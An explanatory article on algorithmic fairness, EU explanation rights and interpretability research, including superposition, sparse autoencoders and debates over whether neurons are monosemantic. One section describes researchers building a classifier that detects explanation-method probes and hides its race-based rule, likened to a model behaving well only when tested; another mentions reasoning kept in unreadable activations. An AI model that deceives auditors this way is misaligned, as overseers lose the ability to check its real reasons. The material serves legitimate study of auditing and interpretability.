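The professors and nurses came from a collection of online biographies that Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues published in 2019. They tried deleting names and pronouns from the biographies before training classifiers to identify people's occupations. This narrowed the gap between the classifiers' accuracy for men and for women but did not close it, because the rest of a biography contains clues to gender.

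Erasing a direction can also leave such clues behind. In 2019 Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg examined lists of numbers that represent words, after other researchers had removed a gender direction from them. Words with similar stereotypes, such as "nurse" and "receptionist", were still close together. A classifier could tell words that had leaned male from those that had leaned female 89% of the time, compared with 98% before the removal.

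The exclusive-or problem shows how this is possible. Suppose that everyone in one group has activations of (0, 1) or (1, 0), equally often, and everyone in the other has (0, 0) or (1, 1), also equally often. Both groups average (0.5, 0.5), so there is no difference in averages to give a direction to erase, and no linear probe can distinguish the groups. But two hidden neurons and an output neuron can distinguish them, and a later layer of the network may contain such neurons. Karvonen and Marks mention a method called LEACE, which makes the groups' averages identical. This guarantees perfect erasure, but only against linear classifiers.

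A model may also produce unequal results without representing group membership. If people in one postcode have defaulted on loans more often, a lender's model can learn to reject applicants from there without inferring anyone's race. Erasing race from the model would then change nothing, even if most people in that postcode are Black. Looking inside the model could show that it uses the postcode directly, but not whether a lender should use it.

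### When definitions of fairness conflict

COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, became the best-known example of such a dispute. Its questionnaire does not ask about race. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica studied more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, the program had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against Black people.

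Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that its ratings meant much the same for both groups. Of the defendants whom it rated medium or high risk, 63% of the Black ones and 59% of the white ones did reoffend. Both sides had their figures right, and a formula that the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published soon afterwards explains why. It relates four quantities:

- p, the base rate, is the share of a group that reoffends;
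- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend;
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the program fails to flag;
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who don't reoffend but whom it flags anyway.

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from counting. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the program correctly flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate.

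Take two groups of 1,000 people with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both, but base rates of 0.5 and 0.2:

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

In both groups, a flag is right 80% of the time and the program catches 80% of reoffenders. Yet a person who won't reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in one group as in the other. To lower the higher false positive rate to 5% while keeping flags right 80% of the time, the program would have to miss 80% of the reoffenders in that group. Selection rates also differ, since the program flags 500 people in one group and 200 in the other.

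In the Florida data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. When base rates differ, an imperfect program that catches any reoffenders cannot equalise both error rates and the positive predictive value (the share of people flagged as high risk who reoffend) across the groups, so somebody has to decide which inequality matters more. Understanding the program completely would not remove this limit, which also applies to models that anyone can read, such as the few simple rules that Cynthia Rudin and colleagues found to be about as accurate on the same data.

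The outcome data can also be misleading. ProPublica's figures count new arrests and charges, and if the police watch one neighbourhood more closely, its residents will seem to reoffend more often. A similar problem affected a program that selected American patients for extra medical care. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The program predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The researchers discovered this by comparing the scores with medical records. An inspection of the program's workings might have found nothing wrong, because the program predicted costs accurately, as its makers intended.

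### Explanations that hide the reason

Someone a model has turned down may care more about what counted against them than about rates. Two popular explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, repeatedly change the details of a case and measure how the model's output changes. For example, if changing a person's age changes the output a lot, the explanation lists age as important.

In 2020 Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues showed how to deceive both LIME and SHAP. The altered cases these methods use often look unlike real people, so a second classifier can learn to recognise them. The researchers built a system that used such a classifier to choose between two rules. It judged real defendants in the COMPAS data by race alone, but when it detected an altered case, it used an irrelevant feature that the researchers had made up. LIME and SHAP then tended to give the irrelevant feature as the main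 reason for the system's decisions, although SHAP was harder to fool.

The trick resembles a language model behaving well only when it detects a test, except that the researchers built this deception on purpose. An auditor who could read the code would find the switch. Without the code, an auditor could take real records and change only the defendant's race, which would usually reveal the bias because the altered cases would be realistic. The person who receives the explanation can't inspect the code or run this test.

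### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the European Union the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, with some exceptions. It also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the company that receives it relies on it heavily, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

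In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU set out what people must be told about automated decisions that affect them. The case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), whoever is responsible for such a decision must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data were used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it. It may be appropriate to explain how far different data would have changed the result. A company that considers the information a trade secret must show it to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

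Companies can provide much of this explanation without interpretability. They can change one entry in the customer's file, run the model again and report, for instance, that two fewer late payments would have changed the result. A list of the network's weights would presumably be inadequate for the same reason as the algorithm. The explanation must describe what was actually applied, so a language model's written reasoning would be a risky basis for it, because that reasoning can be plausible without being accurate. Interpretability could help a court or regulator check whether the stated reason is the real one.

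The AI Act also gives people the right to ask whoever uses a high-risk system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*). The right covers most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, if the decision significantly affects the person in a way they consider harmful. It took effect on 2 August 2026.

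However, the 2026 amendment on EUR-Lex postpones the rules that define high-risk systems and set requirements for them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The right to an explanation still applies from its original date, but it probably has little practical effect until the definition applies. Many systems already on the market by then will also be exempt unless their makers change the design significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

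For now, someone refused credit by a computer has to rely mainly on the GDPR, which is under revision. An early proposal would have weakened its protection against automated decisions. *The Digital Omnibus*, an article by the digital rights group EDRi, reports that a draft compromise between member states dropped that change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. In late November, Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reported that negotiations could begin once the European Parliament had adopted its own position.

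## What makes the insides of a network hard to read?

A regulator who wants to check a lender's stated reason for refusing a loan has to read the network that made the decision. This is hard because many neurons don't stand for just one thing, though some seem to, such as the curve detectors in image networks. If every neuron did, one might represent late payments and another the applicant's age, and the regulator could read the network by looking up which neurons were active.

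The best-known exception is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, the image network that took noodles as a sign of a wok. The neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, according to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues presented it in *Zoom In* (2020) as an example of a polysemantic neuron. When 4e:55 is active, the image may contain a cat or a car, and disabling the neuron may affect how the network recognises both. Researchers once thought people could understand only about 5% of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer, the Chinese journalist 高 (2026) writes in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*.

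### Five features in two neurons

The leading explanation for neurons that respond to several unrelated things has been superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied how this could work in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022).

Suppose a network has only two neurons, A and B, and has to keep track of five features. It can give each feature a direction in the plane, with the five directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72° apart. To store a feature, the network sets the two neurons to the coordinates of its corner. To read a feature, a later neuron multiplies the two activations by the coordinates of that feature's corner and adds the results. If all the directions have length 1, the reading is the cosine of the angle between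 the stored feature and the one being read:

cos 0° = 1, cos 72° = 0.31, cos 144° = −0.81

When only feature 1 is present, its reading is 1, but its two neighbours each have a false reading of 0.31. The later neuron can remove these false readings by subtracting 0.31 and then turning negative results into zero, as ReLU does. This also lowers the true reading from 1 to 0.69.

| Feature | Neuron A | Neuron B | Reading, only 1 present | After threshold | Reading, 1 and 3 present | After threshold |
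|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0.59 | −0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.59 | −0.81 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.31 | −0.95 | 0.31 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

Neuron A helps represent all five features, so anyone who studied it alone would call it polysemantic. The last two columns show how the scheme can fail. When features 1 and 3 are present together, the only reading above the threshold is for feature 2, which is absent. In a similar example from Astral Codex Ten, a network that represents "dog" and "heart" at the same time might read them as "apple".

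Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. If each of the five is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more coincide in only about one input in 1,000. The alternative is to give each neuron one feature and ignore the other three. If the penalty for a wrong reading is the squared error, the pentagon's total penalty is less than a fifth of the alternative's. But if each feature were present half the time, two or more would coincide in 81% of inputs, and the advantage would disappear. Language models have to represent many rare things, such as individual towns, chemicals and minor politicians, so they seem well suited to superposition. They also have thousands of dimensions, which leave room for a huge number of directions that overlap only slightly.

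*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, discusses how a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, with two neurons, two features could have the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). These are at right angles, so the features don't interfere, but both neurons respond to both features.

### Sparse autoencoders and their faults

If superposition is the problem, researchers need to recover the corners of the pentagon from the activations, and a sparse autoencoder is designed to do this. In the toy case, its only input would be pairs of numbers, such as (1, 0), and it would learn a list of five directions. The pair (1, 0) can be written as feature 1 at strength 1, or as the sum of features 2 and 5 at strength 1.62 each. Training penalises the total strength of the features, so the autoencoder learns to use the first.

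In a real model nobody knows the right list, or how long it should be, and the rewritten activations never match the originals exactly. To measure the error, researchers often run the model on the rewritten activations and see how much its loss rises. Bushnaq, in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, argues that the usual scores make the error look smaller than it is. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, and an autoencoder that missed half of a model's features, or even 90% of them, might raise the loss by only a fraction of a unit. He is most critical of a score called "loss recovered", which compares the rise with the one caused by deleting the activations altogether. If deleting them raises the loss from 2 to 10 and rewriting them raises it to 2.4, the score is 95%, even though a loss of 2.4 may be typical of a much weaker model.

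The features also depend on the length of the list. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) describes one feature for Base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. An autoencoder trained with a longer list had three: one mainly for the letters, one for the digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. No particular list is therefore the definitive list of the model's concepts, though the lists may differ only in detail, as a road atlas and a street map do.

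More worryingly, the list of features can change when researchers repeat the training. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that two autoencoders trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, from different random starting weights, shared only about 30% of their features. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* reports that different teams' feature maps of the same model differed, and that seemingly precise features turned out to be vague. These problems may help explain why sparse autoencoders did worse than ordinary probes in Google DeepMind's tests.

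### Another look at the cat and car neuron

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that the original networks had not needed untangling. Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, had helped establish the opposite view when he co-wrote *Zoom In*. He calls the new essay a working hypothesis.

Cammarata started with the neuron 4e:55. Researchers used to study such neurons by having a program generate a picture that activates the neuron as strongly as possible. 高 explains that the generated pictures tended to include whiskers and fur, even when the neuron was responding to something else, because InceptionV1's training photographs included many cats and dogs. Cammarata kept the generated pictures closer to the way real photographs activate the network, and also looked at what suppresses the neuron.

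He concluded that the neuron detects V shapes, such as a cat's pointed face or the front of a car seen at an angle. It also responds to fox faces, flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes suppress it. It does not respond to the face of a dobermann, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

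The cases that don't activate the neuron matter because people can find something in common between almost any two things. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* illustrates this with an invented neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, all made in Italy. Someone who suggested "made in Italy" as the explanation would have to show that the neuron also responds to other Italian products and doesn't respond to a shotgun made elsewhere. The V-shape explanation has passed some such tests.

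*Zoom In* also described a circuit in which a signal for "car" appeared to spread into a group of neurons for dogs. The paper interpreted this as superposition, with the car signal stored among unrelated neurons and read back by later ones. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. With the help of AI agents that traced and ablated the connections, he found that the "dog" neurons detect a pose that cars and dogs can share, in which the object faces the camera and looks the same on both sides. He has found more than a hundred such pose neurons in InceptionV1 and knows of no other published circuit that fits the original description.

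### Growth by offshoots

Cammarata accepts that many neurons respond to a surprising mixture of things. He thinks a neuron starts with one job and adds related ones during training, much as a branch grows smaller branches, and he calls this recursive generalization. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* quotes Cammarata describing another neuron, which responded to "pr", to some Base64 strings and to some Bengali text. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the strings, translated the Bengali and found "pr" words.

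The two explanations make different predictions about a network that is short of neurons. If superposition is the cause, the network should start combining unrelated features. If Cammarata is right, each neuron should cover a broader category, such as cars in general instead of several kinds of car. He trained versions of an updated InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that they remained readable. He also cut one layer of the original design from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. He reported that all ten neurons were readable, and that one detected curves at angles previously covered by ten separate detectors.

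This is good evidence that shortage alone doesn't produce arbitrary mixtures. It is weaker evidence about rare facts in language models, because curves appear in nearly every photograph, and in the pentagon example overlapping features no longer helped when the features were common.

Cammarata thinks InceptionV1's later layers are hard to interpret because of the network's design. In newer designs with the same model size and training data, he could easily interpret 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer. Designers had made the changes to help deep layers learn, and the neurons became easier to interpret as a side effect.

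### How many neurons have one job?

Cammarata's main estimate for language models concerns Qwen3-32B, a model from Alibaba. A ReLU neuron's output is either zero or positive, but each neuron in Qwen multiplies two sums, one of which acts as a gate, and the product can be positive or negative. Cammarata counts poles, which are the strongly positive and strongly negative ends of each neuron. In a preliminary audit, he estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

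The 90% figure counts the positive and negative poles of each neuron separately, so it isn't the share of neurons with one job. A neuron with unrelated jobs at its two ends counts as two poles with one job each. The percentages also depend on how much weak activity to include and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata warns against treating the score as precise, and says he included it because early readers wanted some number.

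In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found that only 1.7% of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL, were interpretable. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model have one main meaning, Hindustan Times reports. With a sample of that size, chance should move the 70% figure by only about four percentage points either way, but the two figures are hard to compare because they measure different things.

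OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* describes the 2023 project, in which GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responded to. GPT-4 then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activation at each token, and the explanation was scored on how well the predictions matched the real activations. The 1.7% seems to be the share of neurons (5,203 of 307,200) whose explanations captured more than half of the variation in activation, which requires a correlation of about 0.71 between the predicted and real values.

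A neuron can have one meaning and still fail this test. If a neuron responds only to ships, but ten times as strongly to sinking ones, "ships" is a correct explanation that predicts its activity poorly. Or the neuron may have a clear meaning that GPT-4 missed. OpenAI noted at the time that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did. Some of the increase from 1.7% to 70% must therefore come from the more lenient standard, and some probably comes from better tools. Scoring the same 500 neurons both ways would show how much. The 1.7% is even harder to compare with the 90% for Qwen, because the models differ too. Mowshowitz, who thinks the work is good, also warns that these two figures are not directly comparable.

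### The replies

IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda found the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought Cammarata defined single-meaning neurons too loosely and that several examples still looked polysemantic.

This is partly a dispute about words. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* distinguishes five things researchers may mean when they say a unit has one meaning: it responds to a coherent set of inputs, it reliably detects one concept, a short description fits it, it plays one causal role, or it can't be split into smaller parts. A unit can meet one standard and fail another. The "do it yourself" neuron, for example, arguably has a coherent history but not a coherent set of inputs. The history may be more interesting to someone studying how training works, but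 an auditor who sees the neuron active still has to work out which of its offshoots is responsible.

Other critics doubted the evidence or its importance. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton could be right even if Cammarata's estimates are accurate. Every transistor in the Atari chip that Jonas and Kording studied has a simple function, but a complete list of those functions would not explain how the chip runs Donkey Kong.

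Clear neurons cannot fully replace the idea of superposition. The neurons in a transformer add their outputs to a shared set of activations, called the residual stream, which carries information from layer to layer. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons but only 1,600 dimensions in its residual stream, so most of the neurons' output directions must overlap with others, however clear each neuron is on its own.

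### Tests of the idea on language models

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) returned to neurons before Cammarata did. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they found that researchers can describe a model's computation with about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features.

In November 2026, Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire published a technical companion to the essay. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer Alibaba model that uses only some of its neurons for each token. They ablated the weakest 92.2% of those neurons' activations every time the model ran, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that researchers can concentrate on the strong activations, which are also the easiest to describe. But Bushnaq's warning about small rises in loss applies here too. If doubling the training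 compute lowers the loss by 3% or 4%, a 2.9% rise cancels most of the gain from a doubling.

The researchers then traced which earlier neurons activate each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these patterns into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron mainly associated with Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, a more cautious claim than the essay's title makes.

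AI agents described each neuron, and the team tested whether the descriptions predicted the neurons' activity. Using only a description, a model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text is unlikely to mention a neuron's topic, such as Colorado. In a harder test, the team ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values that a model had predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The test resembles the replacement test that Jonas and Kording proposed for a microprocessor, and most descriptions would have done badly on it if they were only plausible stories.

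The best evidence from outside Goodfire comes from two Anthropic researchers, Shone and Dunlap (2026). *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* examines both what activates each neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" for a question about a password-cracking tool, John the Ripper, and for another about the Bible, where the answer is the Gospel of John. Judged only by the questions that activate it, this neuron would look clearly polysemantic. An earlier automatic description of what activates it did not mention the name.

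Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. This does not replicate Cammarata's 90% figure, because it excludes neurons that add unrelated concepts at different times. It does support his broader claim that researchers gave up on neurons too early, partly because they had been looking at them in the wrong way.

### Combinations of neurons

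Even if we knew what every neuron represented, we would still have to work out what the neurons do together. Hindustan Times reports a deliberately absurd example from Nanda, in which a neuron for pointed objects forms part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a representation of socks. Ordinary concepts also depend on combinations. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* cites research showing that language models arrange the days of the week in a loop. If Monday is at the top of a circle and the other days follow at equal distances, Tuesday and Sunday are at the same height. A neuron that represented only height would be equally active for both, and studying that neuron alone would not reveal that the model was using a circle.

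Facts are also spread across many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of these neurons represent related concepts. Someone could therefore understand how the model recalls a fact without being able to point to a single place where the model stores it.

Cammarata expects combinations to become easier to understand as the work proceeds. He compares the work to a crossword, in which each answer limits what the neighbouring answers can be. He thinks explaining a whole network may be easier than explaining only the part that concerns deception, but he calls it highly speculative to hope that this will be most of what people need.

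### Parts that compensate for each other

Ablation can mislead researchers about what a part does. Suppose one part of a network adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and a backup part adds ReLU(2 − x), where x is the amount the first part adds. Normally the backup adds nothing and the total is 3. If researchers ablate the first part, the backup adds 2, so the total falls by only 1 and the first part looks much less important than it is. If they ablate only the backup, the total doesn't change and the backup looks useless. They can see that the whole score depends on these two parts only by ablating both, which lowers the total to 0.

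Real models do something similar. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how a small version of GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found attention heads that copy the name "Mary" to the output. When they ablated these heads, other heads that had contributed little before did much of the copying instead. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found in 2024 that such compensation is common, though incomplete and inconsistent. It happens partly because the model rescales its activations to a standard size before producing an output, so removing one contribution makes the remaining ones count for more.

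Researchers who suspect a backup can look for it by ablating several parts at once. But GPT-2 XL's neurons alone form about 47 billion pairs, so nobody can try them all, and some backups may appear only when three or more parts are missing.

### Long chains of reasoning and tool use

Most of this research explains how a model produces one token. That may be enough to understand how it picks a rhyme or adds two numbers. But a model reasoning about a difficult problem may write tens of thousands of tokens. Each token requires another pass through the layers, and each pass depends on the text from earlier ones. If an account of one step is right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, an account of 100 steps will be entirely right only about 37% of the time. Researchers do not need to explain every step, because many hardly affect the answer, but they do have to work out which ones do.

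A model's written reasoning provides a record of its steps, though not always an accurate one. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* describes a design in which the model sends the activations from its last layer back to the first without turning them into words. This removes a bottleneck, because a few written words carry much less information than thousands of activations. But anyone who wanted to follow the reasoning would have to read the activations.

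For an agent that searches the web and runs programs, part of the explanation for its behavior is outside the network. A researcher may understand that a neuron represents "file not found", but to explain why the agent then deleted a folder, they also need to know what was on the disk, what the previous command returned and what the agent had written in its notes an hour earlier.

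## Why has performance risen faster than understanding?

People can build a useful agent, and others can rely on it every day, without anyone knowing how it works. Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and warn that the gap may widen as models grow. It arose even though people were already looking inside networks by 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton was studying what a network's neurons had learned to represent.

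Superposition and backup parts partly explain why understanding has lagged behind performance. But it would probably have lagged even if networks were easier to read, because of how people conduct and fund the research.

### Training needs only a score

Farmers bred cows that gave more milk long before anyone knew about genes, because they only had to measure the milk and breed from the best animals. Training a network similarly lowers the loss without recording why a change helped. Engineers can also try many designs and keep the one with the best score, and Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" suggests this approach will usually win. A company can combine ten improvements that nobody understands as long as the score keeps rising, but explaining the result requires working out what each improvement did and how they affect one another.

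Performance can even be measured on a rough common scale. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single number, its Capabilities Index. The group's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Such scores have faults. For example, a model may have seen the test questions during training, and a test stops being informative once the best models get everything right. But developers can at least use the scores to compare this year's models with last year's.

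### Convincing explanations of random networks

Understanding has no score comparable to those for performance, and explanations can look convincing even when the network has learned nothing. People used to judge saliency maps, which mark an image's most influential pixels, largely by eye. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested them more strictly by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and drawing the maps again. A map that shows what the network has learned should then change beyond recognition.

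Maps made from plain gradients and from a method called GradCAM did change. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works backwards through the network, hardly changed. Some looked very much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture and needs no training.

Other methods failed less obviously. One multiplies each pixel's brightness by its gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to that pixel. Suppose a picture has four pixels, two of them black:

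| Pixel | Brightness | Gradient, trained | Product, trained | Gradient, random | Product, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | −3 | −12 | 2 | 8 |

Both maps highlight pixels 2 and 4 only because the other two are black. The sign for pixel 4 has changed, but a map that shows only the size of each value hides this. Adebayo and colleagues could still make out a bird in such maps of real photographs after randomising several layers.

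Researchers disagreed about the test as well as the maps. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* offered a partial defence three years later, in 2021. It argues that the original comparison did not fully separate the model's effect from other factors, and it describes specially designed tasks on which guided backpropagation did as well as plain gradients.

Sparse autoencoders later had the same problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the open, trained Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder. To score each description, they gave it to a language model with passages in which certain words were marked, and asked whether those words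 activated the feature. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped.

In the random networks, one feature responded to the word "small" and another to "Stark", whether in "Starkville" or "Tony Stark". A feature can pick out a word even in a random network because the network receives the same numbers each time that word appears. When Heap and colleagues instead gave the trained model new random numbers each time a word appeared, the scores fell almost to chance.

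Entropy, which measures how widely a feature's activity is spread over different words, did separate the trained networks from the random ones. It is 0 bits if all the activity falls on one word, and 2 bits if it is spread evenly over four. Entropy rose in the later layers of the trained models, where one would expect more abstract features, and tended to stay lower in the random ones. Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score is not enough to show that sparse autoencoders find anything of interest in trained models, though they do not conclude that the autoencoders find nothing. The scores did differ more clearly in the smallest models.

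### Attempts at a measure

Researchers still use scores of this kind. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model in which only a few neurons can be active at once, which should make each one easier to interpret. GPT-4o mini described 100 of the model's neurons, then used each description to predict which of 20 new passages would activate the neuron. The score was 0.866, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model that predicts text equally well and 0.5 for guessing. The comparison with the ordinary model makes this better evidence than the score alone, but a neuron that responds to a single word would also score highly.

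Part of the difficulty is that researchers test different methods in different ways. They judge a sparse autoencoder by how closely it reproduces the activations, a circuit by how much of the behaviour it accounts for, and a steering direction by how far it changes the output. Barez and colleagues also complain that papers often show selected examples and omit comparisons with simpler methods. They propose that researchers assess every method on five things:

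- faithfulness, or whether the parts that a method ranks as important really have the effects it claims;
- completeness, or how much of the behaviour the explanation covers;
- stability, or whether the finding survives a new random start or a reworded prompt;
- causal validity, or whether the parts are necessary and sufficient for the behaviour and specific to it;
- usefulness to people, or whether the explanation helps someone to predict the model or mend it.

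These can give very different answers about the same part. Suppose again that one part of a network adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and that a backup adds 2 if the first part is missing. The formulas for necessity and sufficiency are:

necessity = 1 − (score without the part) / (normal score) = 1 − 2/3 = 0.33

sufficiency = (score with only that part) / (normal score) = 3/3 = 1

This looks like a minor part if only the first number is reported, but like the whole explanation if only the second is. Barez and colleagues accept that other formulas may be just as good, that any pass mark is somewhat arbitrary, and that running every test may require too many resources. No one has yet turned the proposal into a standard benchmark.

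It is also hard to tell when an explanation is complete, even for tiny networks when researchers know exactly what they compute. In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues explained how small networks learn group operations, a family of mathematical operations that includes addition modulo 113. A year later Stander and colleagues argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025 Wu and colleagues showed that both were incomplete and gave a broader explanation that includes both.

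### Money and people

Performance attracts more money because customers pay for it. In February 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire raised $150 million. Anthropic raised $30 billion the same month, 200 times as much. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic spends money on many things besides training, including its own interpretability team. If it spent a twentieth of the new money on interpretability, that would be ten times what Goodfire raised.

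In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay published in April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for many more people to work on interpretability. He wrote that the field gets less attention than the constant flow of new models but is arguably more important. He urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to give it more resources, and he warned competitors that Anthropic would try to profit from it in industries where explanations are valuable. In mortgage lending, he noted, the law requires lenders to explain their decisions, which keeps opaque models out. If he is right about the demand for explanations, it could fund some interpretability research.

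Amodei also thought that academics could do much of the work without huge amounts of computing power, which is true of many experiments. Barez and colleagues say that, for a model with 9 billion weights, building the kind of stand-in used to study Claude 3.5 Haiku can take thousands of hours on a graphics chip. At $3 an hour, 5,000 hours would cost $15,000, which many university groups could afford. But Barez and colleagues consider the method impractical for the largest models.

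### Who can study the strongest models

Funding alone doesn't give outside researchers access to the internals of a private model. To trace a circuit, they need to read and change the model's activations, but companies that sell access to a model usually provide only the text it generates. Outside researchers therefore work mostly on models with published weights, such as Pythia, Gemma, Llama and Qwen.

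Even the text output of the strongest models is often unavailable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks in 2026 studying how fast AI is improving at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, some of the models it considered were unreleased ones that Anthropic had finished training between July and October.

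METR had unusually good access to Anthropic, including benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder for others to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

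An explanation of why a model works well may help a competitor build a better one. A company therefore has a reason to keep its most useful interpretability findings to itself, which leaves outsiders to rediscover them.

### Methods that need rebuilding

A test question works on any language model, but methods for looking inside a network transfer less easily from one design to another. Amodei recalls that early work on image networks found neurons that responded to cars and wheels. When he and his colleagues moved on to language models in 2021, most of the neurons looked like a jumble, though Cammarata now disputes this. The apparent jumble held up progress until researchers began using sparse autoencoders.

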